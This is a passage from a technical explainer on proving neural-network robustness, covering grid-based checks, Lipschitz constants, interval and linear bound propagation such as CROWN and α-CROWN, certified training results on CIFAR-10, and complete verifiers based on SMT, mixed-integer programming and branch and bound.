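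Newer networks are also sensitive to tiny shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut a 224×224 window out of a 256×256 photograph and moved the window by one pixel, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at least one such shift changed the label for 13.6% of them with ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and for 6.6% with DINOv2, a much larger model. At a shift size of nine pixels, the shares rose to 30.2% and 15.8%.

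The paper's summary gives a higher figure, about 40% for a one-pixel shift, but this is for changes in the network's internal representation of the picture. Shifman and Weiss used that representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. They counted a failure when the shift changed which picture came up, though the label often stays the same when this happens. But even the lower figures make a grid with 12-pixel gaps look very coarse.

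### How a grid becomes a proof

A grid proves robustness if something limits how much the margin can change between its points. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the margin has this property for a transformation with one parameter, and the grid points are a distance h apart and include both ends of the range. Every setting c is then within h/2 of some grid point cᵢ, so

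margin at c ≥ margin at cᵢ − L·h/2.

If the margin is greater than L·h/2 at every grid point, it is positive everywhere.

For example, angles from −10° to 10° in steps of 1° give 21 images. If the margin changes by at most 0.8 per degree, L·h/2 is 0.4. If the smallest of the 21 margins is 0.5, the margin is then at least 0.1 at every angle in the range, including those not tested.

If the margin at 3° is only 0.3, this simple test fails, but using the margins at both ends of each gap gives a better lower bound. Between two neighbouring angles with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin is at least (m₁ + m₂)/2 − L·h/2. If the margins at 2° and 4° are both 0.9, the bound on either side of 3° is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the proof still works. If a gap fails this test too, the verifier can check the angle in the middle and repeat the calculation for each half. It therefore needs closely spaced angles only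 where the margin is small.

L is hard to find. One way is to multiply the rate at which the image changes with the angle by the rate at which the margin changes with the image. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* proves that the first rate is bounded for bilinear interpolation. For the second, calculating a network's smallest valid constant is NP-hard. Multiplying together a bound for each layer is quicker, but the result is often far too high. If this made L 800 per degree instead of 0.8, a margin of 0.5 would require steps smaller than 0.00125°, or about 16,000 images for the same 20° range. A second parameter that needed equally fine steps would raise the number to at least 256 million.

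If the software copies the nearest pixel, no such constant exists. The image jumps at each breakpoint, and the margin can jump with it, however small the change of angle. The same choice that makes a finite list possible therefore rules out this kind of proof:

| How the software treats fractional positions | Finite list of images | Limit on the margin's rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the nearest pixel | Yes, one for all pictures of the same size | No |
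| Blends four pixels and rounds to whole levels | Yes, but longer and different for each picture | No |
| Blends four pixels and keeps the fractions | None of practical length | Yes |

### Searching in steps

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) present DLV, a tool that starts at an image and uses a constraint solver to try every sequence of fixed steps through the surrounding region. They prove that if the search finds no change of label, the whole region is safe, provided that every step is "minimal", meaning that no point within it has a label that differs from the labels at both of its ends.

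If the steps are too large, the search can miss a change of label, as in a small example from the same paper. Huang and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, then examined a square that extends one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). With steps of one unit, the search checked nine points, and all nine had the same label, even though the label changes inside the square. The team then repeated the search on the outputs of the network's first layer, where the steps corresponded to different points in the plane, and found one with the other label.

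The paper states that calculating minimal steps is not practical. When pixel values are whole grey levels, changing one pixel by one level is a minimal step, because no image lies in between. But a search using these steps has to visit every image in the pixel-noise ball, which contains up to 10^1466 images for a CIFAR-10 picture at a radius of one level.

DLV reduces the work by examining only part of the network. On MNIST, it starts in the first hidden layer, selects at most 150 of that layer's 21,632 values, and changes each by −1, 0 or +1. That still allows about 10^71 combinations, so the tool also assumes that the picture's features are independent and searches them in small groups. A "safe" verdict depends on these assumptions, but any wrongly labelled image the tool finds is a counterexample even if they are false.

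### When the constant is only an estimate

GeoRobust, the search tool from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, doesn't need a known value of L. It builds on DIRECT, a general method for finding the lowest point of a function, and treats the allowed settings as a box with one dimension per parameter. It divides this box into smaller ones and keeps dividing those that could contain the lowest margin, either because the margin at their centre is low or because they are large enough to contain a much lower one.

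Every box eventually gets divided, so the search approaches the true minimum. After T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found is less than

K / (T + 1)^(1/n)

above the true minimum, where K is the margin's Lipschitz constant over the box. Reducing this limit by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many rounds with one parameter and 10,000 times as many with four. And because the tool doesn't know K, it can't use the formula to tell when it has searched long enough.

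When it stops, GeoRobust estimates the constant from the steepest slope between tested settings. It multiplies that slope by the size of the box with the lowest margin, subtracts the product from that margin, and reports the image as verified if the difference is positive. This can wrongly verify an image if the margin changes faster somewhere between the tested settings. Suppose the margins at 0°, 1° and 2° are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. The steepest slope is 0.1 per degree, so the estimated minimum is about 0.85, but a narrow dip to −0.2 at 0.5° would fit the same three measurements. The estimate also assumes that the box with the lowest tested margin contains the true minimum.

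In the paper's tests, GeoRobust verified 98.2% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 50° and 66.4% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30°. A fine grid search gave the same percentages. However, the grid search was also the paper's ground truth, so this agreement can't reveal failures between grid points.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, GeoRobust took an average of 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four. This speed makes it useful for finding failures in large networks, but a "verified" result from GeoRobust is a weaker claim than one from a sound verifier.

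A proved constant is easier to obtain for a single pixel than for a whole network, because the formula for a transformed pixel is short. Balunović and colleagues use such constants to turn samples of each pixel's value into bounds that hold at every setting of the transformation, which they then pass to a bound-propagation verifier. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a camera that moves or turns in three dimensions.

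For a camera turning sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u takes its colour from a position whose formula has the denominator

f·cos ψ − (u − x_c)·sin ψ,

where f is the camera's focal length and x_c is the column at the centre of the image. Near an angle where this denominator reaches zero, the source position moves arbitrarily fast, so a valid constant exists only if the range excludes such angles. For camera movements in general, Durand and colleagues also assume a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it, and a lens whose distortion is known.

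### Rounding the input on purpose

Jia and Rinard avoid the question of what happens between grid points by making sure that the network never receives such points. The rounding layer in front of their collision-avoidance networks replaces an evenly spaced input x with

q(x) = s · round((x − b)/s) + b,

where s is the spacing of the allowed values and b is an offset. The distance to the other aircraft has unevenly spaced values, so the layer picks the nearest of 32 from a list. Two inputs that round to the same values get exactly the same scores.

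Rounding has little downside in this case because the networks compress a large table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of inputs, and the rounding grid uses the same combinations. Training therefore stays the same, and the larger network agrees with the table's recommended manoeuvre at 98.5% of the entries. The rounding layer adds about 2% to the running time. Earlier simulations by other researchers had found that using the nearest table entry gives effective advice in flight.

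Jia and Rinard compared enumeration with ReluVal on two network sizes. The property they tested requires the network to advise a strong left turn when another aircraft is close by in a certain position, even if the network previously advised a weak right turn.

| Check | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| All 860,672 rounded inputs | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| The 60 inputs checked for this property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
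| ReluVal, for this property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |

The larger network has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons and the smaller one has five of 50. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network, while checking the 60 inputs took the same time on both. The two methods prove different statements, though, because ReluVal analyses the network without the rounding layer, over a continuous range of inputs. Enumeration can run the same code that will run in the aircraft, which avoids errors from a verifier's simplified model of floating-point arithmetic.

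The list of 60 inputs also appears to be too short. The property covers directions to the other aircraft between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, and the allowed values are about 0.157 apart. A direction of −0.395 is in this range but rounds to −0.471, which is not. The list should therefore include three directions (−0.157, −0.314 and −0.471). With two speeds for the aircraft itself, three for the other aircraft and one heading, the total should be a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. Jia and Rinard seem to have checked only the grid points inside the range, although their definition correctly includes every value to which an allowed input can round. Adding the missing inputs would barely change the running time, but without them the check does not fully prove the property.

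### Why the same trick fails for pixels

The collision-avoidance networks take the quantities that vary, such as distance and direction, as inputs, so a layer can round them directly. An image classifier takes only pixels as input, so no layer can round the camera's tilt angle to the nearest whole degree.

Another approach can sometimes reduce many transformed images to one. Shifman and Weiss score every possible smaller window of a picture using only the pixels inside it, then pass only the highest-scoring window to the classifier. In a circular shift, columns that leave on one side return on the other. If the method also treats the picture as circular, it finds the same windows after every whole-pixel shift and picks the same one, so the label provably stays the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to a real camera's movement, because the chosen window can move out of view or a higher-scoring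 one can come in. For DINOv2, the method reduced the share of photographs whose label changed under a one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

Neither method makes enumeration possible for independent pixel noise. Five inputs with at most 41 values each give fewer than a million combinations, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Even if a layer rounded each of those to black or white, there would be about 10^924 possible images.

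A pixel-noise ball contains only some of these, because noise can't push every value across a rounding boundary. Suppose the layer rounds to steps of 32 grey levels and the noise is at most 8 levels in either direction. If the values are spread evenly, about half of them can round to two results, which leaves 2^1536, or about 10^462, pictures to check. A list of a billion pictures can cover every combination of only about 30 such values.

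## How can one calculation cover infinitely many images?

The pixel-noise ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph contains far too many images to list, but the minimum and maximum of each of the 3,072 pixel values describe it completely, in 6,144 numbers. Bound propagation starts from these numbers and computes lower and upper limits through the network, ending with limits on the margin.

### Carrying intervals through the layers

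The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lowest and a highest value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules in terms of each interval's centre and radius. Suppose a neuron forms the weighted sum z = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, and each vᵢ lies within rᵢ of a centre μᵢ. Then z lies in the interval with

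centre b + w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ and radius |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ.

The absolute values are needed because, in the worst case, each input is at the end of its interval that moves z in the same direction as the others. For example, let z = 2v₁ − 3v₂ + 0.5, with v₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and v₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so z lies between 0.4 and 1.4.

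For a ReLU, the verifier applies max(0, z) to both ends of the interval, which works because max(0, z) never falls as z rises. An interval from −0.3 to 0.7 becomes one from 0 to 0.7. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues subtract the two classes' weights before calculating an interval, so that a single weighted sum gives the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores. This can give a tighter limit than calculating an interval for each score and subtracting the highest "dog" score from the lowest "cat" score, because those two extremes may never occur on the same image. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give an example in which one score is at least 1 and the other at most 2. Subtracting these limits gives −1, which doesn't show that the first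 score is always higher. Subtracting the scores themselves cancels a shared term and raises the lower limit to 1, which proves that it is.

### A true property that intervals cannot prove

The same kind of loss happens inside the network, where no rearrangement of the last layer can prevent it. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the margin

margin(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

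For any x, one of the two ReLUs outputs |x| and the other outputs 0, so the margin is 1.2 − |x|. Its lowest value is 0.2, at x = −1 and x = 1, so the property holds.

In interval arithmetic, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, and each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1. The lower limit on the margin is therefore 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, and the proof fails. A margin of −0.8 would require x to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second. Each neuron's interval is exact, but interval arithmetic combines them as if the neurons could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. In an image classifier, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, and impossible combinations like this one accumulate from layer to layer.

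### Lines instead of intervals

A verifier can keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues' *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and DeepPoly, from Singh and colleagues, both do this, using essentially the same lines for ReLU.

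Suppose the verifier already knows that the weighted sum z entering a neuron lies between l and u. There are three cases:

| Limits on z | Lower line for ReLU(z) | Upper line for ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| l < 0 < u | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

In the first two cases the neuron is stable, meaning it is either off for every image in the set or on for every one, and the lines describe it exactly. Only unstable neurons, those in the last row, can make the bound inexact.

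The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above the line between these points. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It is valid for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

In the example, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. The first neuron receives x and the second receives −x, which gives

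ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which proves the property and happens to be the exact minimum. The calculation works because it keeps x as a symbol until the end, so the rise in one neuron offsets the fall in the other.

### Substituting back to the pixels

With many layers, the verifier works backwards from the margin:

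1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Replace each z in those lines with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms. The result is a weighted sum of the preceding layer's outputs.
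4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixel values are left.

The margin is now at least a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c for some numbers a₁, …, aₙ and c. Over a ball of radius ε, this expression is lowest when each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum. Its minimum is therefore its value at the original image minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), which the verifier can compute without a search. If the image has several rival classes, the verifier repeats the calculation for each one.

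A verifier may also stop the substitution at an earlier layer and use that layer's numerical bounds. This is faster but gives looser bounds, and stopping immediately at every neuron reduces the method to interval arithmetic.

The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, so the verifier must compute those limits for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. CROWN does this by the same backward substitution, starting with the first layer and treating each neuron as if it were the output. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

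Using simpler limits for the hidden neurons can make the final bound too loose to be useful. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two graphics processors and used intervals for some of the hidden neurons. The lower limits on the scores were up to 5.6 lower than with ordinary CROWN on a four-layer MNIST network, and up to 792 lower on a six-layer one. These bounds were all still sound, but a limit hundreds of units too low can't prove a realistic margin.

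### Tuning the lower slopes

The upper line for an unstable neuron is fixed once l and u are known, but the verifier can choose the lower slope α. CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so they use 1 when u is larger than |l| and 0 when u is smaller. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. By switching to the area rule, Zhang and colleagues raised the average radius they could certify by 21% on a large MNIST network and 26% on a CIFAR-10 network.

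But the area rule chooses each neuron's slope separately, and the best slope also depends on the rest of the network. Let x now lie between −1 and 2, and let the margin be 0.3 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals 0.3 + |x| and so never falls below 0.3. The first neuron has l = −1 and u = 2, so its slope is 1. The second has l = −2 and u = 1, so its slope is 0. The resulting lower bound is 0.3 + x, which drops to −0.7 at x = −1 and so fails to prove that the margin is positive.

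With slopes α₁ and α₂, the bound is 0.3 + (α₁ − α₂)x. If the slopes are equal, x cancels and the bound is 0.3, the true minimum. α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. As long as α₁ is larger than α₂, the bound is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.3 − (α₁ − α₂), so lowering α₁ and raising α₂ increases this minimum. With steps of 0.25, the slopes go from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) and then to (0.5, 0.5), and the minimum rises from −0.7 to −0.2 to 0.3.

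*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this use of gradients to tighten linear bounds quickly. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the algorithm step by step and treats DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation steps. After each step, the algorithm resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Each step requires another full backward pass, so tighter bounds take longer to compute. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the result is still correct if the user stops early, though it may be looser.

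Intervals would have proved this property, because neither ReLU output can be negative. So linear bounds with badly chosen slopes can be worse than plain intervals, and a verifier can calculate both and keep the higher limit.

### When the lines fail too

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a small network whose two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. Its first two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the margin is 2.5 minus the sum of these two outputs.

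When both neurons are on, their outputs sum to 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, its output is also at most 2, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5. With intervals, each output can be as high as 2, which gives a lower limit of −1.5 on the margin. With lines, each output has the upper line 0.5z + 1. These sum to x₁ + 2, which gives a limit of −0.5, better than with intervals but still below zero. Optimising the lower slopes can't help, because both outputs have negative coefficients, so the bound uses only the upper lines.

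A network can still be safe when the limit is negative. The linear bound is lowest where x₁ = 1, so the verifier can run the network there to look for a counterexample. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the margin is 0.5, so the label is correct and the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. It must answer "unknown" or split the set, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes for the verifier α,β-CROWN.

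Another remedy is to bound each neuron more tightly. CROWN and DeepPoly keep one lower line per neuron, but an unstable ReLU has two valid ones, because its output is always at least 0 and at least its input z. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. This triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph (a region is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points). Backward substitution can't easily use all three lines, because each choice between two lower lines doubles the number of combinations. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can use all three for every neuron.

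*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, builds on an earlier finding by Salman and colleagues that no fast propagation method of the time could give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles. Salman's team called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and found that it often prevents a proof. In the two-pixel network, for example, both neurons receive 1 and output 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but each triangle also allows an output of 1.5. The linear program therefore allows a sum of 3 there, and its lower limit on the margin is also −0.5, which is too low for a proof.

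A constraint on several neurons together can overcome the barrier. In the example, adding "the two outputs sum to at most 2" to the linear program gives a limit of 0.5 and proves the property. Useful constraints are hard to find in a large network because the number of possible groups of neurons is enormous and each group takes extra work to analyse.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues pass the barrier with one neuron at a time by relating its output directly to its separate inputs instead of to their weighted sum z. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so

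ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

The sum is at most 2, which is again the exact answer. The triangle loses this information because it depends only on x₁ + x₂, and a sum of 1 could come from many pairs of pixel values.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the team's algorithm avoids listing them. For any given point, it finds the inequality that the point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, and adds only that one. In their tests, a fast propagation method built on this idea verified more images than the best possible method limited to triangles.

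Current tools combine several of these improvements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, optimises the limits on hidden neurons together with the final bound, which also makes the triangles smaller. The tool then adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of neuron values.

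### Training a network for tight bounds

Better bounds help only to a limited extent when most of a network's neurons are unstable. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues could rule out one randomly chosen wrong label within an average radius of 0.00169. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half a grey level, so the original is the only image with whole grey levels within that radius.

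Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. Gowal and colleagues calculate interval bounds for every training image and form a worst-case set of scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and all others at their upper limits. They then minimise

κ × (error on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case scores).

The team starts with ordinary training, where κ = 1 and the radius is zero. They then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise the radius to its target, because starting with the full radius makes training unstable. Training can tighten the bounds by shrinking weights, since an interval's radius depends on their sizes, or by moving a neuron's range away from zero so that the neuron becomes stable. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) adapts this kind of training to changes such as rotation.

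Interval bounds work best for training, even though they are the loosest. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness of the interval loss. With tighter relaxations, a small change in the weights can make the loss jump, so it is harder to minimise.

Pure interval training, however, lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary images, because it penalises the network for worst cases that can't occur, which restricts the weights. Newer methods therefore mix the interval loss with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images produced by an attack such as PGD. The mixed loss is no longer a sound bound on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a verifier proves it on the finished network, regardless of how the network was trained.

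De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how much training matters. All four networks in it have the same seven-layer design, and two are trained only on attacked images. The other two use CC-Dist, De Palma's method, which combines adversarial and interval training and also pushes the network's internal values towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher":

| Radius | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
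|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial only | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial only | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, with at most ten minutes of verification per image. At two grey levels, the adversarially trained network withstands the attack slightly more often than the CC-Dist network, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about it, so its true robustness could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. For the CC-Dist network, the range is about six percentage points wide. A user who needs proofs loses nearly 7 percentage points of ordinary accuracy at this radius and 23 at eight grey levels.

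### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on this collection. Its method, AD-CERT, also uses an adversarially trained teacher. It trains the network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged image, and adds the interval loss as a separate term.

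Their comparison includes plain interval training and SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs. SortNet's design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change in any pixel value, so a margin above 2ε on the original image is already a proof for the whole ball. The results, with De Palma's averages over six CC-Dist networks, are:

| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
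|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval training | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At two grey levels, the newer methods are clearly better than plain interval training, with about 9 points more certified accuracy and 12 to 14 points more ordinary accuracy. At eight grey levels, they have almost no advantage in certified accuracy. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.8 points there, but De Palma's average has a margin of error of half a point, and individual networks vary by more than that.

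The strong results for plain interval training come from *CTBENCH* (2024), which retrained older methods with carefully chosen settings and found that much of the newer methods' claimed advantage disappeared. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of test images at eight grey levels with the same basic method in 2018, so eight years of work on ReLU networks have added less than 4 percentage points.

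The weight on the interval term largely determines a network's balance between accuracy and provability. As Melis and colleagues reduced this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, ordinary accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the network's bounds became too loose for the verifier.

For AD-CERT at eight grey levels, loose bounds are no longer the main obstacle. The network gives the correct label under attack on 36.69% of test images, and the verifier proves robustness on 35.84%, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. On the remaining 63%, either the network is wrong on the original image or the attack has found a counterexample, so verifying those images would require a better network.

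## How do verifiers settle what the bounds leave open?

For the two-pixel network with the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), linear bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.5, although its true minimum is 0.5. A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. It can do this because a ReLU network is linear within any region where no neuron switches on or off. A computer can quickly find the lowest margin in one region by solving a linear program, but the number of regions makes the whole problem difficult.

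### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

The earliest complete methods for ReLU networks give a solver a list of conditions that a counterexample would have to meet. Bunel and colleagues' formulation has one variable for each pixel value, each weighted sum z and each neuron output a. The pixels must lie in the perturbation set, each z must equal its weighted sum, each a must equal max(0, z), and the margin must be zero or less. Any values that meet all the conditions are a counterexample, and if no such values exist, the property holds.

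Without the conditions a = max(0, z), the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, could solve the problem. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends this algorithm to ReLUs. It gives every variable a value, even if some conditions fail, and then repairs the failed conditions one at a time. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear conditions and a loose version of the ReLU conditions. If there are none, there is no counterexample. Otherwise Reluplex corrects a ReLU output that doesn't match its input, which may break a linear condition again. These repairs can keep undoing one another, so when Reluplex has corrected one ReLU too many times, it splits the problem into a case with z ≤ 0 and a = 0 and a case with z ≥ 0 and a = z.

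For the network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a counterexample needs two ReLU outputs that sum to at least 1.2. The linear step might propose x = 0 with both outputs at 0.6. Both should be 0 there, but correcting them breaks the condition on their sum. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the outputs are x and 0, so x would have to be at least 1.2, which is out of range. The same argument rules out a counterexample with x ≤ 0, which proves the property.

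Combining logical cases with arithmetic like this is called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps this approach and adds bound propagation, which can show that a neuron is stable before the solver has to split it. Ehlers's tool, Planet, assigns "on" or "off" to the neurons one at a time and checks after each step whether the choices so far are still possible.

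### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Another exact method uses a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Bunel and colleagues give an encoding from Tjeng and Tedrake that adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

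If δ is 0, the neuron is off, because the first and third inequalities force a to be 0 and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ is 1, the neuron is on, because the second and fourth force a to equal z. Stable neurons don't need this variable.

The mixed-integer program is the linear program with triangles, plus the requirement that every δ be whole. If δ can be fractional, the two upper limits on a for a given z are equal at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where both are u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper line of the triangle around the ReLU. Tighter values of l and u help by shrinking the triangles and making some neurons stable.

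General-purpose solvers can handle this encoding, and they work well on small networks because they have been developed over a long time. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for smaller networks, with α-CROWN computing the bounds on the hidden neurons.

### Bound, split and bound again

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound, an older method from optimisation. For verification, it works as follows:

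1. Calculate a lower limit on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is above zero, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the label is wrong, stop with a counterexample.
3. If the label is correct, split the set in two and add both pieces to a list.
4. Take a piece from the list and treat it in the same way, dropping it if its lower limit is above zero.
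5. When the list is empty, the property holds for the whole set.

The designer of a verifier has to choose how to calculate the bounds, where to split and which piece to examine next. Bunel's team improved the bounds and the splits, which made verification almost a hundred times faster in their tests than the best earlier method.

Splitting the input range can make plain intervals sufficient. For the one-input network with the margin 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), intervals alone give a lower limit of −0.8. Suppose the range is split at 0. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the margin is at least 0.2. For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so the limit is again 0.2. The margin is positive on both pieces, so the property holds.

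Splitting at 0.5 instead takes longer. The piece from 0.5 to 1 passes with a limit of 0.2, but the limit for the piece from −1 to 0.5 is 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3. Splitting this piece at its midpoint, −0.25, gives limits of 0.2 and 0.45, which completes the proof with three pieces.

In the example, splitting the input at 0 also fixes both neurons. In a larger network, the verifier usually has to choose between splitting an input range and splitting a neuron. Halving the range of one pixel value barely changes the bounds of an image classifier, and halving all 3,072 ranges of a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2^3072 boxes. Tools therefore tend to split input ranges in networks with few inputs and to split neurons in image classifiers.

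Splitting neurons also settles the two-pixel network, using the upper line 0.5z + 1 for any neuron that is still undecided:

| State of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | State of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| undecided | undecided | −0.5 |
| off | undecided | 0.5, proved |
| on | undecided | −0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5, proved |
| on | off | 0.5, proved |

Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the proof needs only three pieces, because a single bound covers both patterns with the first neuron off.

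Splitting neurons always ends, because once every unstable neuron is fixed on or off, the network is linear in that piece and a linear program finds the exact minimum. Splitting input ranges tightens the bounds as the pieces shrink, so it ends if the true minimum is above zero. If the minimum is exactly zero, the search may run forever without hitting the one input that reaches it.

### Choosing the next piece

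The order in which the verifier examines the pieces matters only when there is a counterexample to find. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which gives each unsettled piece the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min.

Here p is the piece's negative lower limit, p_min is the lowest limit, K is the number of ReLUs, depth is the number of splits that led to the piece, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A very negative limit may indicate a real violation, and a limit that stays negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm, because each split removes some of the relaxation's error.

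In the paper's small example, the first split produces two pieces, with limits of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN explores the −2.65 piece first and finds a counterexample by splitting it further, which takes two fewer bound calculations than going level by level. ABONN also spends some time on pieces with lower scores, in case the score is misleading.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which uses a similar score. One version always picks the piece that the score ranks as most likely to contain a counterexample. Another picks more randomly at first and gradually follows the score more closely, so running it again with a different random seed may find a counterexample that the first run missed.

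ABONN was up to 24.7 times faster than existing tools on CIFAR-10, and Oliva up to 80 times. Oliva gained most on instances with a counterexample. If the network is robust, the verifier has to settle every piece, whatever order it takes them in.

### Carrying the splits into the bounds

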